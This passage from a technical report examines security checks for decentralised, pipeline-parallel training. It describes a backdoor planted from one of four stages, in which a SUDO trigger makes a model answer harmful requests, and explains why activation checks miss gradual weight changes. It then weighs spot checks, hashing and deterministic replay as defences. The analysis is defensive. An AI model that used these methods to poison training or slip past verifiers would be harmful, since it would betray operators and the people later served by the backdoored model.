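An attacker in a pipeline would also have less control than these researchers did. With eight replicas, only about an eighth of the batches pass through any one worker, so the other stages would train mostly on activations without the push. They might learn to handle activations with and without the push, and compensate for it less. All of these experiments used finished models, and a push might work differently on a model that is still learning basic language.

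### A backdoor from one stage of four

A worker can also steer training by changing its weights, without tampering with the messages it sends. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on conversations about finance. They split the model's sixteen layers into four equal stages, with one worker each. The attacker ran the second stage and saw neither the text nor the model's answers.

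The attacker does most of its work before the shared run. It trains a private copy of the same public model, changing only the four layers it will later hold. The copy learns to answer harmful requests if the prompt ends with the trigger word SUDO, and to refuse them otherwise. The difference between the new and original weights contains the backdoor. During the shared run, the attacker trains its stage as usual but gradually adds this difference to its weights.

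Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model harmful requests that it hadn't seen in training, and a separate safety model judged the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 20% |
| Fine-tuning with the attack, trigger present | 94% |
| The same after later safety training, trigger present | Over 60% |

The 20% in the first row is a side effect of fine-tuning on finance conversations. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, reports that the attacked model behaved much like the normal one when the trigger was absent. Its validation loss also stayed close to that of the normal run. An operator who checked only the loss and ordinary answers would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

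In a control experiment, the attacker added the same weight changes all at once at the start. This caused a large spike in validation loss, and later safety training removed the backdoor. Adding the changes gradually therefore made the backdoor harder to notice and remove.

The experiment convincingly shows that one stage can be enough, but it doesn't show how generally the attack works. Ersoy and colleagues describe it as "independent of the learned domain or dataset", although they tested one small model on one fine-tuning dataset. They took the test requests from the same collection as the examples used to train the backdoor, so the attack might succeed less often on other kinds of harmful requests. The later safety training used a learning rate only one tenth of that used to create the backdoor, and stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

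### Correct messages from altered weights

This attack differs from almost everything in SENTINEL's tests, where attackers changed or replaced their messages. If $\theta$ stands for the weights a stage should have and $\Delta$ for the attacker's change, the worker sends

$$h_{\text{out}} = f(h_{\text{in}};\,\theta+\Delta).$$

The worker sends forward the activations its layers produce from the input, and the gradient it sends back is correct for the weights it holds. It cheats only when it updates those weights.

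The strictest gradient test described earlier would therefore miss the change. It compares the returned gradient with the stage's forward computation, and the two match because both use the altered weights. Lu and colleagues' duplicated computation would reveal the change only if the checking worker kept and updated its own copy of the weights. If the worker received fresh copies from the attacker, both machines would get the same result.

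Statistical checks could still detect side effects of the altered weights on ordinary text. These effects may be small, because the attacker trained its layers to refuse harmful requests as usual when the trigger was absent. The checks would miss the backdoor's main effect, since the finance conversations presumably contained no harmful requests ending with the trigger, so the verifier would never receive the activations that make the model comply.

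No published test seems to have run this attack against SENTINEL or any other activation check. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work, and Dolatabadi and colleagues say they focus on disruption and list backdoors as a separate threat. Gensyn concludes that "learning based verification systems may not provide any security". That goes further than the evidence, because the study showed only that the attack barely changes the loss. Activation checks don't measure loss, and nobody has reported their deviation scores for such a run.

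### Would honest replicas dilute the change?

Ersoy and colleagues used one worker per stage. With several replicas of a stage, honest workers would average their weights with the attacker's, which would weaken the attacker's change but not remove it. If one of eight replicas changes a weight by 0.08, all eight end up with a change of 0.01. If three of the eight make the same change, all eight end up with a change of 0.03.

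Dilution could still defeat the attack, because a backdoor at an eighth of its strength might not work. The attacker could try a larger change to compensate, but the spike in the all-at-once run suggests that large changes are easier to notice. Nobody has measured how the success rate depends on the number of honest replicas.

The operator could also use a median or a rule such as Krum when the replicas average their weights, since all the replicas hold the same layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't analyze cheating during averaging, but they point to such rules as the remedy. But these rules offer only limited protection against backdoors, because Baruch and colleagues needed only small shifts to plant them.

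Further honest training may not reverse the weight changes either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that when a steering effect was built into the weights of five models, routine fine-tuning left the weight changes in place, even in runs where the model's behaviour returned to normal. Honest training might therefore suppress a backdoor's behaviour, but probably only if the training text creates pressure to change it, and text without the trigger creates little.

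### Does the attacker need the original model?

The attacker has to prepare its weight changes on a model that closely matches the one in the shared run. This is easy in fine-tuning, because participants usually start from a public model. Ersoy and colleagues acknowledge the requirement but argue that a decentralised run can hardly avoid using a public model, since a company that gave strangers parts of a private model would reveal its weights.

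The attacker must also know which layers it will hold. But it could prepare separate changes for each possible stage, so hiding this information would mainly make the attack more work.

The need to train a matching private copy of the model in advance protects a run that starts from random weights much better than one that fine-tunes a public model. A contributor to a run like Pluralis-8B holds only one stage, so it can't train such a copy. Most of this protection would disappear if the operator published complete checkpoints during training, or if attackers in different stages pooled their weights. Ersoy and colleagues tested only fine-tuning from a public model, so the attack's chances of success in pretraining are unknown.

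### Would slow changes show over time?

The narrow training that creates the backdoor might leave a trace in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports such traces in 33 models narrowly trained to do things like believe false facts or give risky financial advice. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran each model and its original on the same unrelated web text and averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the models. Without them, it did so in only 39%, even when it asked the models ten times as many questions.

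This is encouraging, but to make the comparison, a verifier would have to run the original layers on the same text, repeating the work that statistical checks are meant to avoid. None of the 33 models had a backdoor designed to stay inactive without a trigger. Mixing ordinary text into the training also removed most of the traces. In the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, normal fine-tuning continues alongside the weight changes, which may similarly hide the traces.

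SENTINEL's reference average is poorly suited to detecting slow changes. With a decay rate of 0.9, it trails a steady change by about ten steps. If a stage has only one worker, as in the backdoor study, the verifier compares each message with an average of that worker's own recent messages. The deviation scores would then reflect only about ten steps of change, however large the total change had become.

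With several replicas, keeping a separate average for each worker, as suggested earlier, would work better because the verifier could compare workers with each other. The comparison would work best before the replicas average their weights, while only the attacker's copy contains the change. In Pluralis-8B, each weight went 400 steps between averagings, which would leave time to collect evidence. Once averaging spreads the change into the shared model, honest workers also compute with altered weights, so their activations move in the same direction as the attacker's and the difference between them shrinks.

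## How should these checks be tested and combined with spot checks?

Dolatabadi and colleagues measure SENTINEL's success mainly by its average F1 over a list of attacks, so the result depends heavily on which attacks they include. On C4, F1 averages 80.5 over their 24 attacks. Without the four attacks that reverse or randomly flip gradient signs, the average would be 96.6. Adding four more attacks of that kind to the original 24 would lower it to 69.

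F1 also doesn't measure how much harm the missed attackers do. It was almost the same for noise added to activations as for the 99% version of "invisible noise" on gradients, but the activation noise barely raised the loss on C4, while the gradient noise raised it by 0.124.

A real attacker can also choose its attack after learning how the check works. If the attacker always stays just inside the limits, the detection rate is zero for every threshold, so F1 can't show which threshold is better.

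### Damage against false alarms

In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a better measure for plants where an attacker can falsify sensor readings or commands. They assume that the attacker knows the check and its threshold and never triggers an alarm. For each threshold, they work out two numbers:

1. They run the plant without attacks and divide the running time by the number of false alarms.
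2. They look for the attack that does the most damage per unit of time without an alarm.

Plotting the damage against the time between false alarms gives a curve for each detector. The better detector allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

Researchers tried this on a small water treatment plant. A linear model of the plant's acidity, combined with a test that adds up deviations over time, detected all of their initial attacks. But an attacker who stayed below the test's threshold could make the water acidic enough to damage the filters in under three minutes, even with a more detailed linear model in place. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

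The curves also showed the value of adding up small deviations. A simple test raises an alarm if a single reading differs from the prediction by more than $\tau$, so an attacker can falsify every reading by almost $\tau$. The alternative keeps a running total,

$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta),$$

where $r_k$ is the latest deviation and $\delta$ is an allowance for normal noise. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker can use up that threshold once, but afterwards it can falsify each reading only by about $\delta$. In a tank that overflowed if the real level was 0.3 metres above the reported one, the running total prevented overflows with one false alarm every 170 minutes. The simple test could do so only with many more false alarms.

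SENTINEL's violation counter is closer to the simple test, because it counts only messages outside the limits. A worker whose scores are always slightly high but within the limits never gets a violation. A running total for each worker would detect such a worker.

### The same curve for training

For a disruption attack, the damage could be the extra validation loss at the end of a run, compared with a clean run of the same length. For a backdoor, it could be how much more often the model misbehaves when the trigger is present. These need separate curves, since a check may limit one kind of damage and not the other. The measure of false positives would be the number of honest workers banned per thousand days of work, which is more useful to an operator than an error rate per message.

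The published attacks give only a lower bound on such a curve, because a better attack might do more damage at the same settings. For example, with settings that banned nobody in clean runs, SENTINEL let through gradient sign flips that raised the loss by up to 0.171 on C4.

Urbina and colleagues point out that real plants are best for measuring false alarms and simulations are best for trying attacks. The same is probably true of training. An operator could run the check on a public network for a few weeks and log whom it would have banned. It could then try the attacks on a small private copy of the system.

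### What a fair test must state

Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them, had a similar problem. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published detectors by designing attacks for each one. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, though the designers of most of them had already tried such adaptive attacks themselves. Researchers who propose a defence now generally have to show that they made a serious attempt to break it.

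SENTINEL's test of an informed attacker follows this practice only in part.

| What a test should state | SENTINEL's informed attacker |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | How the reference average works, but the attack doesn't use the scores or their limits |
| How many replicas it holds | Two of the eight in each attacked stage |
| Whether it optimises its changes against the check | No, it uses a fixed formula |
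| How long the run lasts | 5,000 steps, the first 1,000 without attacks |
| What it is trying to achieve | A push towards a fixed target, but the results cover only detection and loss |

The third row probably matters most. A tester could build the stronger attack suggested earlier by searching for the most useful change on a private copy of the model. After each small adjustment, the tester would compute the four scores and undo any part of the adjustment that took them outside their limits. The run also has to be long enough for small biases to add up.

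### Recomputing a small sample

Even a well-tested statistical check will leave some room for tampering. An operator can reduce it with spot checks, in which a trusted machine repeats a few of a worker's steps and compares the results. If it picks each step with probability $p$, it catches a worker that tampers with $k$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Steps with tampering | Caught if $p=1\%$ | Caught if $p=5\%$ |
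|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 500 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The operator would have to repeat 45% of all steps to catch the five-step attack 95% of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks damage training within a few steps. But their statistical check catches those attacks well, usually with a ban after about six steps. Spot checks are much better against attacks that continue for hundreds of steps, however normal the messages look.

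The statistical check limits how much damage a worker can do in one step without being flagged, and spot checks limit how many steps it can do this for before it is caught. If each step is spot-checked with probability $p$, a worker that does damage $d$ in every step does $d/p$ on average before it is caught, which is 100 steps' worth of damage at $p=1\%$. The gradient sign flips that SENTINEL missed went on for up to 4,000 steps, so spot checks at this rate would probably have prevented most of the harm.

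Spot checks could also reduce false bans. The operator could recompute each flagged message and ban the worker only if the results differ, instead of counting flags towards a ban. If 1% of honest messages raise a flag, this adds about 1% to the computation. The operator could then set tighter limits. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a pipeline.

### Getting the same result on different machines

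A spot check is easiest to interpret if an honest repeat gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum of 1,004 rounds back down. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, so an honest repeat on a different GPU can give different numbers.

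*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations on every machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 datacentre GPUs. Anyone can repeat any step of that run on a single Nvidia GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor and get identical results. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) used a method that needs less computation but works only if the checker has the same type of GPU and the same software as the worker. The repeats matched exactly in all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

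| Method | Where results match exactly | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| Verde | Different Nvidia GPUs | 67% more time on an A100 and 374% more on a T4, for a model with 1 billion weights |
| OPEN-1B | Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors | About five times slower than optimised software |
| ReplayAudit | The same type of GPU and software | 13% to 50% more time for a model with 7 billion weights |

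These overheads apply to every step, not just the ones the operator repeats. Repeating 1% of steps adds little computation by comparison. OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown is much worse than the twofold slowdown usually quoted for full duplication, although duplication has the same rounding problem. Donaghy and colleagues also trained with 8-bit numbers to limit the slowdown. After 400 billion tokens, the loss was about 0.2 higher than with ordinary 16-bit training. That increase is larger than the one SENTINEL's undetected sign flips caused in a different model. A volunteer network would probably do better to keep a few checking machines of each common GPU type.

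Another option is to accept small differences between the repeated results and the recorded ones, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does to allow for rounding. Xia and colleagues object that an attacker could hide small changes within this tolerance and let them accumulate. The concern is fair, but rounding differences should be far smaller than the 15% that SENTINEL's limits allow, so even an approximate comparison would leave an attacker much less room.

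### Proving where the weights came from

A spot check that uses a worker's altered weights only confirms the worker's message, as full duplication would, so the check must also cover how the weights changed.

The worker can commit to its results with hashes, short fingerprints that change if any number in the data changes. Jin and colleagues designed a scheme for companies that fine-tune models in the cloud. It divides training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, and records hashes at the edges of each block. This would suit a pipeline well, because the messages between stages already lie at such edges. Combined with the random draw in ReplayAudit, it could work as follows:

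1. The operator records the hash of the stage's starting weights.
2. After each step, the worker submits hashes of its new weights, its optimiser state (the running averages that determine the next update) and the messages it received and sent.
3. Only then does the operator decide at random whether to check that step.
4. For a chosen step, the worker uploads its earlier weights and optimiser state. The checker confirms that they match the previous hashes, repeats the step and compares both the messages and the new weights.

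If the worker knew in advance which steps would be checked, it could behave honestly for just those steps. The hashes also have to form a chain, so that each step starts from the weights the previous step ended with.

The uploads are a practical obstacle. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B has about 1.2 billion weights. At 32-bit precision, the weights and the state of an optimiser like AdamW total about 15 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes to send at 200 megabits per second. The worker would also have to store old copies until the operator had decided. Hashing also took OPEN-1B about six seconds per step, which lowered the speed on the full cluster by 22%.

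In networks like Agora, the weights also change when replicas average them, so the checker would have to repeat the averaging from recorded contributions. None of these four papers tests this step in a pipeline run by strangers.

A more serious problem is that slow attacks don't always involve many false updates. Gensyn's figures for the backdoor planted from one stage imply only about ten additions to the weights, one every 25 steps. The updates in between can all be computed correctly from the altered weights. A spot check of 1% of updates would catch this attacker only 9.6% of the time, and the operator would have to repeat 26% of updates to catch it 95% of the time. If the attacker spread the same change over all 250 steps, the 1% check would catch it 92% of the time. The attacker therefore has a reason to make a few larger changes, which might stand out in the size of the weight updates.

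### Choosing which steps to repeat

Xia and colleagues use unusual update sizes and changes in loss to decide where to look. They rank all steps by these two measures, spend 80% of the checks on the top 15% and choose the rest at random. The results depended on the kind of cheating:

- When a worker used four times the agreed learning rate in 5 of 100 steps, 12 checks gave a 90% chance of picking one of them, against 37 with purely random choice. The audit took 49% less time.
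- When a worker skipped five updates, none of them ranked in the top 15%. The same chance required 46 checks, and the audit took 38% longer.

Calculating these numbers required knowing where the cheating was, so an operator couldn't count on the same savings. The worker also reports the measures itself, although repeating the work can also expose a false report.

An operator could rank messages by SENTINEL's scores in the same way, but it would still need enough random checks to catch attackers with normal scores. If it repeats 1% of steps and chooses four fifths of those by highest score, only 0.2% of steps get a random check. Its chance of catching a 500-step attack with normal scores then falls to 63%, from 99.3% when all the checks are random.

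### When volunteers do the checking

If the operator has too few machines to repeat the steps itself, it could ask other volunteers to do so, but they might make false accusations. Verde settles such disputes without a powerful referee. The two sides compare hashes of their saved states to find the interval where they began to disagree. They rerun that interval, saving more often, and keep narrowing the dispute to a single step and then to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee computes only that operation. With 20 saved states per round, each side reruns less than 6% of the disputed work.

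This identifies the cheater as long as one of the two volunteers is honest. If they collude, they report the same result and no dispute arises, so the operator would have to choose the second volunteer at random. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for a second machine, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they need at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task itself. Proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 125 million weights, a tenth the size of one Pluralis-8B stage.
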